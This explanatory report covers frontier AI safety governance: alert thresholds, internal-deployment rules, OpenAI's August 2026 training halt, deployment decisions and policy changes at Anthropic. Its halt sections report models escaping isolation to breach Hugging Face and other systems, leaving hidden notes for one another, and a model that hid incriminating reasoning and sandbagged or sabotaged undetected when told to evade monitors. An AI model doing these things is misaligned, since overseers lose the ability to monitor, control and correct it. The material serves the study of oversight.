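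Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. It calls the gap a safety buffer but doesn't publish a figure for it.

A rough figure is easy to work out. The earlier formula for an alert threshold assumed that a score rises by a fixed number of points a month, and it allowed no time to prepare safeguards. Many measures of AI ability grow by a fixed percentage instead, so a doubling time suits them better. Let T now be the doubling time, d the interval between checks, and L the time the company needs to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, the model passes the alert threshold A just after a check. The company finds out d months later and needs another L months to get ready. By then, the model's score has grown from A to

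A × 2^((d+L)/T).

This must be no higher than the capability threshold C, so the highest safe alert threshold is

A = C / 2^((d+L)/T).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. If a company checks every 3 months and needs 3 months to prepare safeguards, the alert threshold has to be lower than the capability threshold by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. A capability threshold of 80 hours would therefore need an alert threshold of about 25 hours.

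The result depends heavily on how quickly the company can check and respond:

| Months between checks (d) | Months to prepare safeguards (L) | Factor | Alert threshold if C is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 37 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 25 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 14 hours |
| 3 | 0, because training stops at the alert | 1.8 | 45 hours |

In the last row, the company stops training as soon as it finds that the model has passed the alert threshold. The model then doesn't improve while staff prepare the safeguards, so L drops out of the formula. A company willing to stop can therefore use a much higher alert threshold than one that intends to keep training.

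Task length measures danger only indirectly. A model that can do 25 hours of programming work may still be poor at attacking a hospital's network, while a model with a shorter time horizon may be good at deceiving its monitors. Tests can also understate what a model can do, and if they might do so by a factor of 1.5, the alert threshold in the main example drops from 25 hours to about 17. Even so, the calculation suggests that an alert should come around six months before the critical level, which is hard to describe as "marginally earlier". Google could reply that its critical levels measure something that grows more slowly, but without a published figure, nobody outside the company can check this.

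Google may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing margin. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company in a hurry could easily use it to ignore a warning. Google carries out its risk process "as appropriate" during development, but the full assessment it commits to for a new frontier model comes before the first external deployment, by which time employees may have been using the model for some time.

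Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold margin and tests every three months. In October 2024, it replaced the margin with informal estimates of how much further progress would improve its models. It also changed the testing schedule to every six months' worth of post-training improvements, or every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with gains in efficiency. In its change log, Anthropic explains that the three-month schedule had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict precisely how large the margin should be. The criticism of a rigid timetable is fair, but uncertainty about the margin is at least as good a reason to choose a large one as to stop specifying one.

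### What the companies require for internal use

Anthropic and Google have rules for some models that employees use internally, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies some safeguards while a model is still in development.

| Company | When the rule applies | What the company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Staff can use the model in the meantime |
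| Google DeepMind | It plans a high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached one of its levels for misalignment or AI research | Decide first that the residual risk is acceptable | The rule doesn't cover further training |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release | Have safeguards in place during development | It is unclear how good the safeguards must be |

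Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. At Anthropic, the 30 days run from the date the company decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, not from the date staff start using it, so a slow decision delays publication. Anthropic also publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months. These must cover such models, including at least any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also explain how the company decided to use such models between reports and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

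The main benefit of Anthropic's rule is that outsiders can learn about a risky model that the company hasn't released. Staff may also be more careful because they know they will have to defend their decision in public. But publication can't prevent harm that occurs during the first 30 days, and it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop the model.

Google requires a governance body to accept the residual risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins, if the model has reached one of the relevant levels. A deployment is high-risk if it could enable severe threat scenarios, for example when employees use a model to build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. For misuse, including cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards on use only for external deployment. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own employees.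 It also expects adequate protection for the model's weights, even if the model never leaves the company.

These differences would matter if a model still in training could attack well-protected systems without help. OpenAI's framework would require safeguards at that point. Google's would require security for the weights, but the safeguards on use required at its cyber level could wait until external release. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so the 30-day rule would apply only if staff were using the model and Anthropic concluded that it significantly increased the risks from misalignment or automated research.

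OpenAI's rule takes effect earliest, but it is hard to check whether the company has met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, calls the direction of the planned safeguards against misuse reasonable but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Without that standard, OpenAI has to decide during a crisis how much protection is adequate.

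The companies also disagree about whether to pause development if others don't. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, including when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, or when all the competitors who have or will soon have such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

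### Why OpenAI halted training in August 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work after two separate events. One was a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

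Forlini also reports that the models had been working together for months before the break-in and leaving one another notes that employees didn't know about. OpenAI monitored its models, but it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. Tests at set intervals would probably not have filled this gap, since a model can do well on a test and still misbehave between tests.

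The other event was a set of test results for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help
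- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. It confirmed that Astra was Critical on 1 September, 25 days after finding that it could not rule this out. The company tightened its controls during those 25 days, while the risk was uncertain but potentially severe, instead of waiting for proof.

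OpenAI could have had more warning. In February, six months earlier, it had released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In the main example above, six months is enough time for one checking interval and for preparing safeguards. Yet when the Astra results came in, much of the company's work with the model didn't meet the controls it now considered necessary. Models at the High level needed safeguards of their own, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have used that level as an alert to prepare for Critical.

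### What stopped, and what it took to restart

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the company's account of the halt. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After the Astra results, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls.

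OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The halt was partial, as the company continued with smaller training runs, other research and its commercial products. Forlini notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

Each piece of work had to meet new security requirements before it could restart. OpenAI required stronger isolation for anything that ran code written by a model. It also separated networks so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments.

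Monitoring now had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. For Astra, it had to cover every use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.

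OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a good design for a go/no-go decision because the work stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue, and nobody has to persuade senior managers first. However, a capable model could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the rule works best alongside strong isolation.

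For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence that its models were behaving as intended and that the safeguards worked. But it didn't publish a required score or say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it based its later decision to restart on a standard it had set beforehand.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies considerably by type of work. eWeek describes this as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring, which overstates the amount. If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's computing, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also reported that the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but didn't give an amount. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the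 computing needed to investigate the break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### From the halt to Astra's release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the run restarted because the new safety and security requirements were in place. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

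The same post confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

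OpenAI justified releasing the model anyway by citing safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. On misuse, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws.

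To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises signs of a test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

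OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

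These results weaken the checks that should come before release, even though they don't show that Astra does such things without instructions. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. Alert thresholds depend on tests that measure a model's real ability, and the 30-minute rule depends on monitors noticing a problem. A later model that underperforms on purpose could stay below an alert threshold it should have passed.

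OpenAI also added two decision points between training and public release. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must pass alignment tests before internal use, then go through a period of restricted use before more employees can work with them as coding agents.

The halt is some evidence that a leading developer can stop alone and stay competitive. OpenAI paused without an agreement from its competitors and still released its most capable model within a month. But the pause was short and partial, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a company had to stop for a year while others kept going. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace of development between companies and between countries. In October, OpenAI promised to publish concrete proposals for doing so.

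### The rules after the halt

In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the existing text dated from 2023. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

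By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, relates the company's practices to the EU Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). Both frameworks predate the halt. Unless OpenAI adds the 30-minute rule and the new tests for internal use to one of its formal frameworks, it can relax those requirements without formally revising either document.

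## Deciding whether to deploy

By the time an organisation decides whether to deploy a system, most of the people involved want to deploy it. The benefits agency has paid for its fraud tool, caseworkers have learned to use it, and a minister may have announced a start date. The agency can resist this pressure by following steps in a fixed order. It sets criteria, collects evidence, gives it to a named official, and records what the official decided and why.

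### Setting criteria before seeing results

When the agency approved development, it required the tool to wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of honest claims and to catch at least 80% of fraud. With 49,000 honest claims a month, a tool that just met this standard would stop about 784 honest people's payments every month. The official should see that number next to the percentage, because approving the tool means accepting those suspensions.

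Under MEASURE 2.6, NIST expects an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the agency, failing safely could mean sending an unfamiliar kind of claim to a caseworker while the payment continues. Under MANAGE 1.1, NIST then expects the organisation to decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed, since a tool could pass every safety test and still catch too little fraud to be worth using.

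The AI Act is more specific about the order of safeguards. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the provider could make the fraud tool less sensitive, a warning in the manual wouldn't be enough.

The residual risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall risk has to be judged separately because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

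Under Article 9(6) to (8), providers must test that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider can define them in advance, as required, and still choose lenient ones.

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers for general-purpose models with systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain which tiers are acceptable. Signatories can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk. They must also leave a safety margin because a model's abilities might improve later, tests might understate them, and people might get around its safeguards. Measure 4.2 commits signatories to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

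The April 2025 US memorandum M-25-21 mostly specifies work that federal agencies must do for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. An agency could adopt all seven and still deploy a tool with a high error rate, because the memorandum sets no maximum.

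| Rule | What it requires before deployment | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| NIST MEASURE 2.6 and MANAGE 1.1 | Residual risk within the organisation's own tolerance, and a decision to proceed | The organisation chooses its response |
| AI Act Article 9(5)–(8) | Acceptable residual risk, and tests against thresholds set beforehand | The provider can't lawfully market the system once the rules apply |
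| Code Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Acceptable risks, with a safety margin | The signatory adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model, and assesses it again |
| M-25-21 | Pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and the other minimum practices | The agency stops using the system, unless it grants a waiver |

All four leave it to the organisation to decide how much risk is too much. A reviewer therefore needs to see what number the organisation chose, when, and why. Without a firm criterion, encouraging results can outweigh a warning that is harder to measure. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease and withdrew it within days.

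### How much a test can show

If an organisation requires a system to fail less than once in 1,000 uses, passing 500 tests without a failure is weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would pass all 500 tests about 61% of the time.

To find out how many tests are enough, let p be the highest acceptable failure rate and n the number of trials. A system that fails at rate p gets through all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 5%:

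(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

With p at 1 in 1,000, the organisation needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it wants to allow for one failure, it needs about 4,750 trials, and for two failures about 6,300. The extra trials are worth paying for because a short test also rejects many good systems:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the system fails 1 in 2,000 times | Chance of passing if it fails 1 in 10,000 times |
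|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

A system that fails once in 2,000 uses has half the failure rate the criterion allows, but it would still fail the 3,000-trial test more than three-quarters of the time. A team confident in its system therefore has good reason to plan a longer test.

But the team has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose it runs 3,000 trials, sees one failure, extends the test to 4,750, sees another and extends it again to 6,300. Each test is valid on its own, but extending the test twice gives a bad system three chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 9% of the time, almost twice the 5% that the team would report.

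The agency's tool has a looser criterion, but the same problem arises. If it wrongly flags 70 of 5,000 honest past claims, the measured rate of 1.4% appears to meet the criterion, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. If it wrongly flags 280 of 20,000, the measured rate is the same but the upper limit falls to about 1.5%, so the agency can be reasonably confident that the tool meets its criterion. The agency also needs enough confirmed fraud cases. Catching 83% of fraudulent claims establishes a true rate of at least 80% if the sample contains 1,000 such claims, but not if it contains 200.

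All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose 10% of the honest claimants in the test data have irregular work, and the tool wrongly flags 8% of them and 0.8% of the others. Overall, it wrongly flags 1.52% of honest claimants, which is within the criterion. If a recession raises the share with irregular work to 20%, the rate rises to 2.24%, and the unchanged tool stops about 1,100 honest people's payments a month. In MEASURE 2.3 and 2.5, NIST calls for tests in conditions similar to deployment and a record of how far the results generalise.

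The assumption is even less reliable for deliberate misuse, because attackers choose their inputs and keep trying. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also ask experts to attack the system, though the results are harder to convert into a failure rate.

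Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Who makes the decision

The agency should give the decision to an official who can say no without risking their own career. The project's manager is a poor choice because their next promotion may depend on a launch. In MEASURE 1.3, NIST calls for assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. Under the 2023 version of Canada's directive, higher-stakes systems needed more senior approval. A department's deputy head had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board had to approve a Level IV system.

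Under the AI Act, the provider of the agency's tool would mostly judge its own work. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including those that decide on benefits, the provider does the assessment itself, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body too. Self-assessment is faster and cheaper, and the provider knows the system best, but it also has a financial interest in finding the residual risk acceptable.

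Frontier developers also decide for themselves, though they divide the work differently. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the framework itself, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice, while the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. In October 2025, during a restructuring that the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed, OpenAI agreed that this committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

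Google leaves the decision to governance bodies inside the company. The February 2025 version of its framework gave examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but an outsider can't easily tell which body would decide on a particular model or whether one member could block its deployment.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, decide together whether to deploy a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires them to consider internal feedback on the company's risk assessment and any available outside feedback. They then tell their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and trust must approve the assessment only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk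 that other developers' models already create.

The three companies therefore let safety staff and outside experts advise, but people inside the company ordinarily make the decision. OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to overrule management. Anthropic's trust has more influence over the evidence, because it can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. That review may still come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the risk assessment within a week of the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it is working towards completing external reviews before the board and trust do theirs.

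### Go, go with conditions, hold or stop

The agency's official can approve the tool if it meets both criteria in a large enough test. If it falls slightly short, the official could approve it on condition that a caseworker checks each flag before any payment stops, or approve it only for a small group of claimants. The official could also postpone the decision until the team has tested another 15,000 past claims, or end the project.

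A condition on deployment works only if someone can check it. An auditor can check whether caseworkers followed the rule "no payment stops until a caseworker has recorded a reason", but "caseworkers will exercise care" is too vague to check. A hold needs an end date or a required result. Otherwise, the system can end up cancelled without anyone having to justify it, or approved without anyone clearly deciding to approve it.

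M-25-21 also allows an agency's Chief AI Officer to waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system, after determining in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to track and report its waivers.

Some waivers make sense. During a flood, months of public consultation could delay a tool that finds people who need rescue. But "unacceptable impediment" is a broad test, and the memorandum also makes Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting the use of AI. A reviewer should look for evidence that the requirement itself would have caused the problem, since a team that started testing late could describe almost any requirement as an impediment.

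On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the decision as proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

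*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because if only release were delayed, employees could still train and use a more capable model, with the risks that internal use brings. Delaying training postpones those risks as well.

Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore has a minimum length and a review date, but "satisfied" is a much looser standard than a measured result. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence about what a long pause would cost, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

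### Recording the reasons

The official should write down the reasons for the decision before the system goes live, while the outcome is still unknown. In MANAGE 1.4, NIST calls for a record of the residual risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to include the results of an independent review and a record of who accepts the risk.

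The Code of Practice asks for more detail. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must explain in its Model Report, which normally goes to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market:

- why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold
- how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders contributed

The conditions are especially useful because they let people monitor whether a past decision still holds. In the example above, the fraud tool's wrongful-flag rate in percent is 0.8 + 7.2s, where s is the share of honest claimants with irregular work. The rate reaches the 1.6% limit when s is about 11%, so the agency could write that its approval no longer holds if the share exceeds 11%. This leaves little room, since the share in the test data was already 10%.

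### Anthropic's move away from required pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pause rule that could block a deployment. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic couldn't provide the required safeguards, the company had to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

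Version 3.0 replaced this rule on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
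| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the required pause with Risk Reports, public goals and delays that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
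| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold, and requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

A Risk Report covers each way a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must explain in the report whether the benefits justify that risk, and must say so if it considers the risk significant in absolute terms. This is more informative than a statement that a model is below a threshold, but the policy sets no maximum risk above which the company has to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could conclude that the benefits outweigh a high risk, publish their reasoning and proceed.

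Anthropic doesn't publish a full Risk Report with every release. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of the new model's risks.

Version 3.4 still requires delays only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold, and only in two cases. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its closest competitors can show that their models are safe, it must delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

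Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless competitor. They also don't cover a situation in which Anthropic can't tell how safe its competitors are, because both depend on strong or clear evidence. Pressure to release would probably be greatest in these circumstances, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

### The new policy's first serious test

Such judgements have already proved hard for the automated research threshold. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time.

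According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic had assessed that model as below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's expected pace and the second concerns a single model.

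The August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

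This supports one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for changing its policy, that preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

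An ambiguous threshold doesn't have to lead to a weaker rule, though. Under its old policy, Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adding the safeguards as a precaution. It could have kept treating a threshold as crossed whenever it couldn't rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

The episode also shows what external review can add, since METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's account and readers learned how close the result was. But METR published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the Risk Report covered, too late to influence how Anthropic used those models in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of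 the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

### Would a pause by one company make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the required pause is that the least careful developers would set the pace if more careful ones paused. This is a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone may be unable to produce the result they would all prefer. A company that stops may also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

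The argument for continuing depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless competitor adds 4. If the careful developer pauses, its 1 point disappears, so the pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the competitor's contribution by more than 1 point, perhaps because the competitor no longer has a safer rival to match. If the careful developer's models become more dangerous and add 3 points, the competitor's contribution would have to rise by more than 3. The case for continuing therefore weakens as the careful developer's models get riskier, unless its influence on others, which nobody has measured, grows just as fast.

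In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes a leading AI company strongly influences other companies' practices. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices, partly to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others without leading, though less powerfully.

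That concession matters to critics because a company that can lead on safety from second place has less reason to stay in front. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

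If every company reasons this way, each can point to its competitors' risks as a reason to continue, and nobody stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit this. When Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison, it must analyse its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, describe what it has done to warn the public, and get approval from the board and trust. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

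These conditions make it harder for a company to casually use competition as an excuse, but the company decides whether it has met them. The strongest defence of Anthropic's change is that a company may not keep a promise to stop indefinitely while others continue when the time comes, and that it is better to rewrite the promise openly than to break it quietly. Anthropic also says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet.

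Even so, the timing of the rewrite gives outsiders a reason to doubt Anthropic's other commitments. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automated research, so it removed a binding rule shortly before the rule might have applied. Anthropic's delay in November and OpenAI's partial halt also show that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks.

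### What governments can block

If companies can't bind themselves, governments could do it for them, but most governments have more power to act after a release than before it. In the EU, providers don't need a licence to release a general-purpose model. The European Commission can fine a provider and can now also order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems once those rules apply. A provider that expects a recall may delay a release, but regulators have to find the problem themselves and then act quickly.

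Governments require approval for some uses of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep many kinds of AI medical device off the market until the manufacturer shows they are safe and effective. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many public generative AI services before launch, although its rules focus heavily on the content those services produce.

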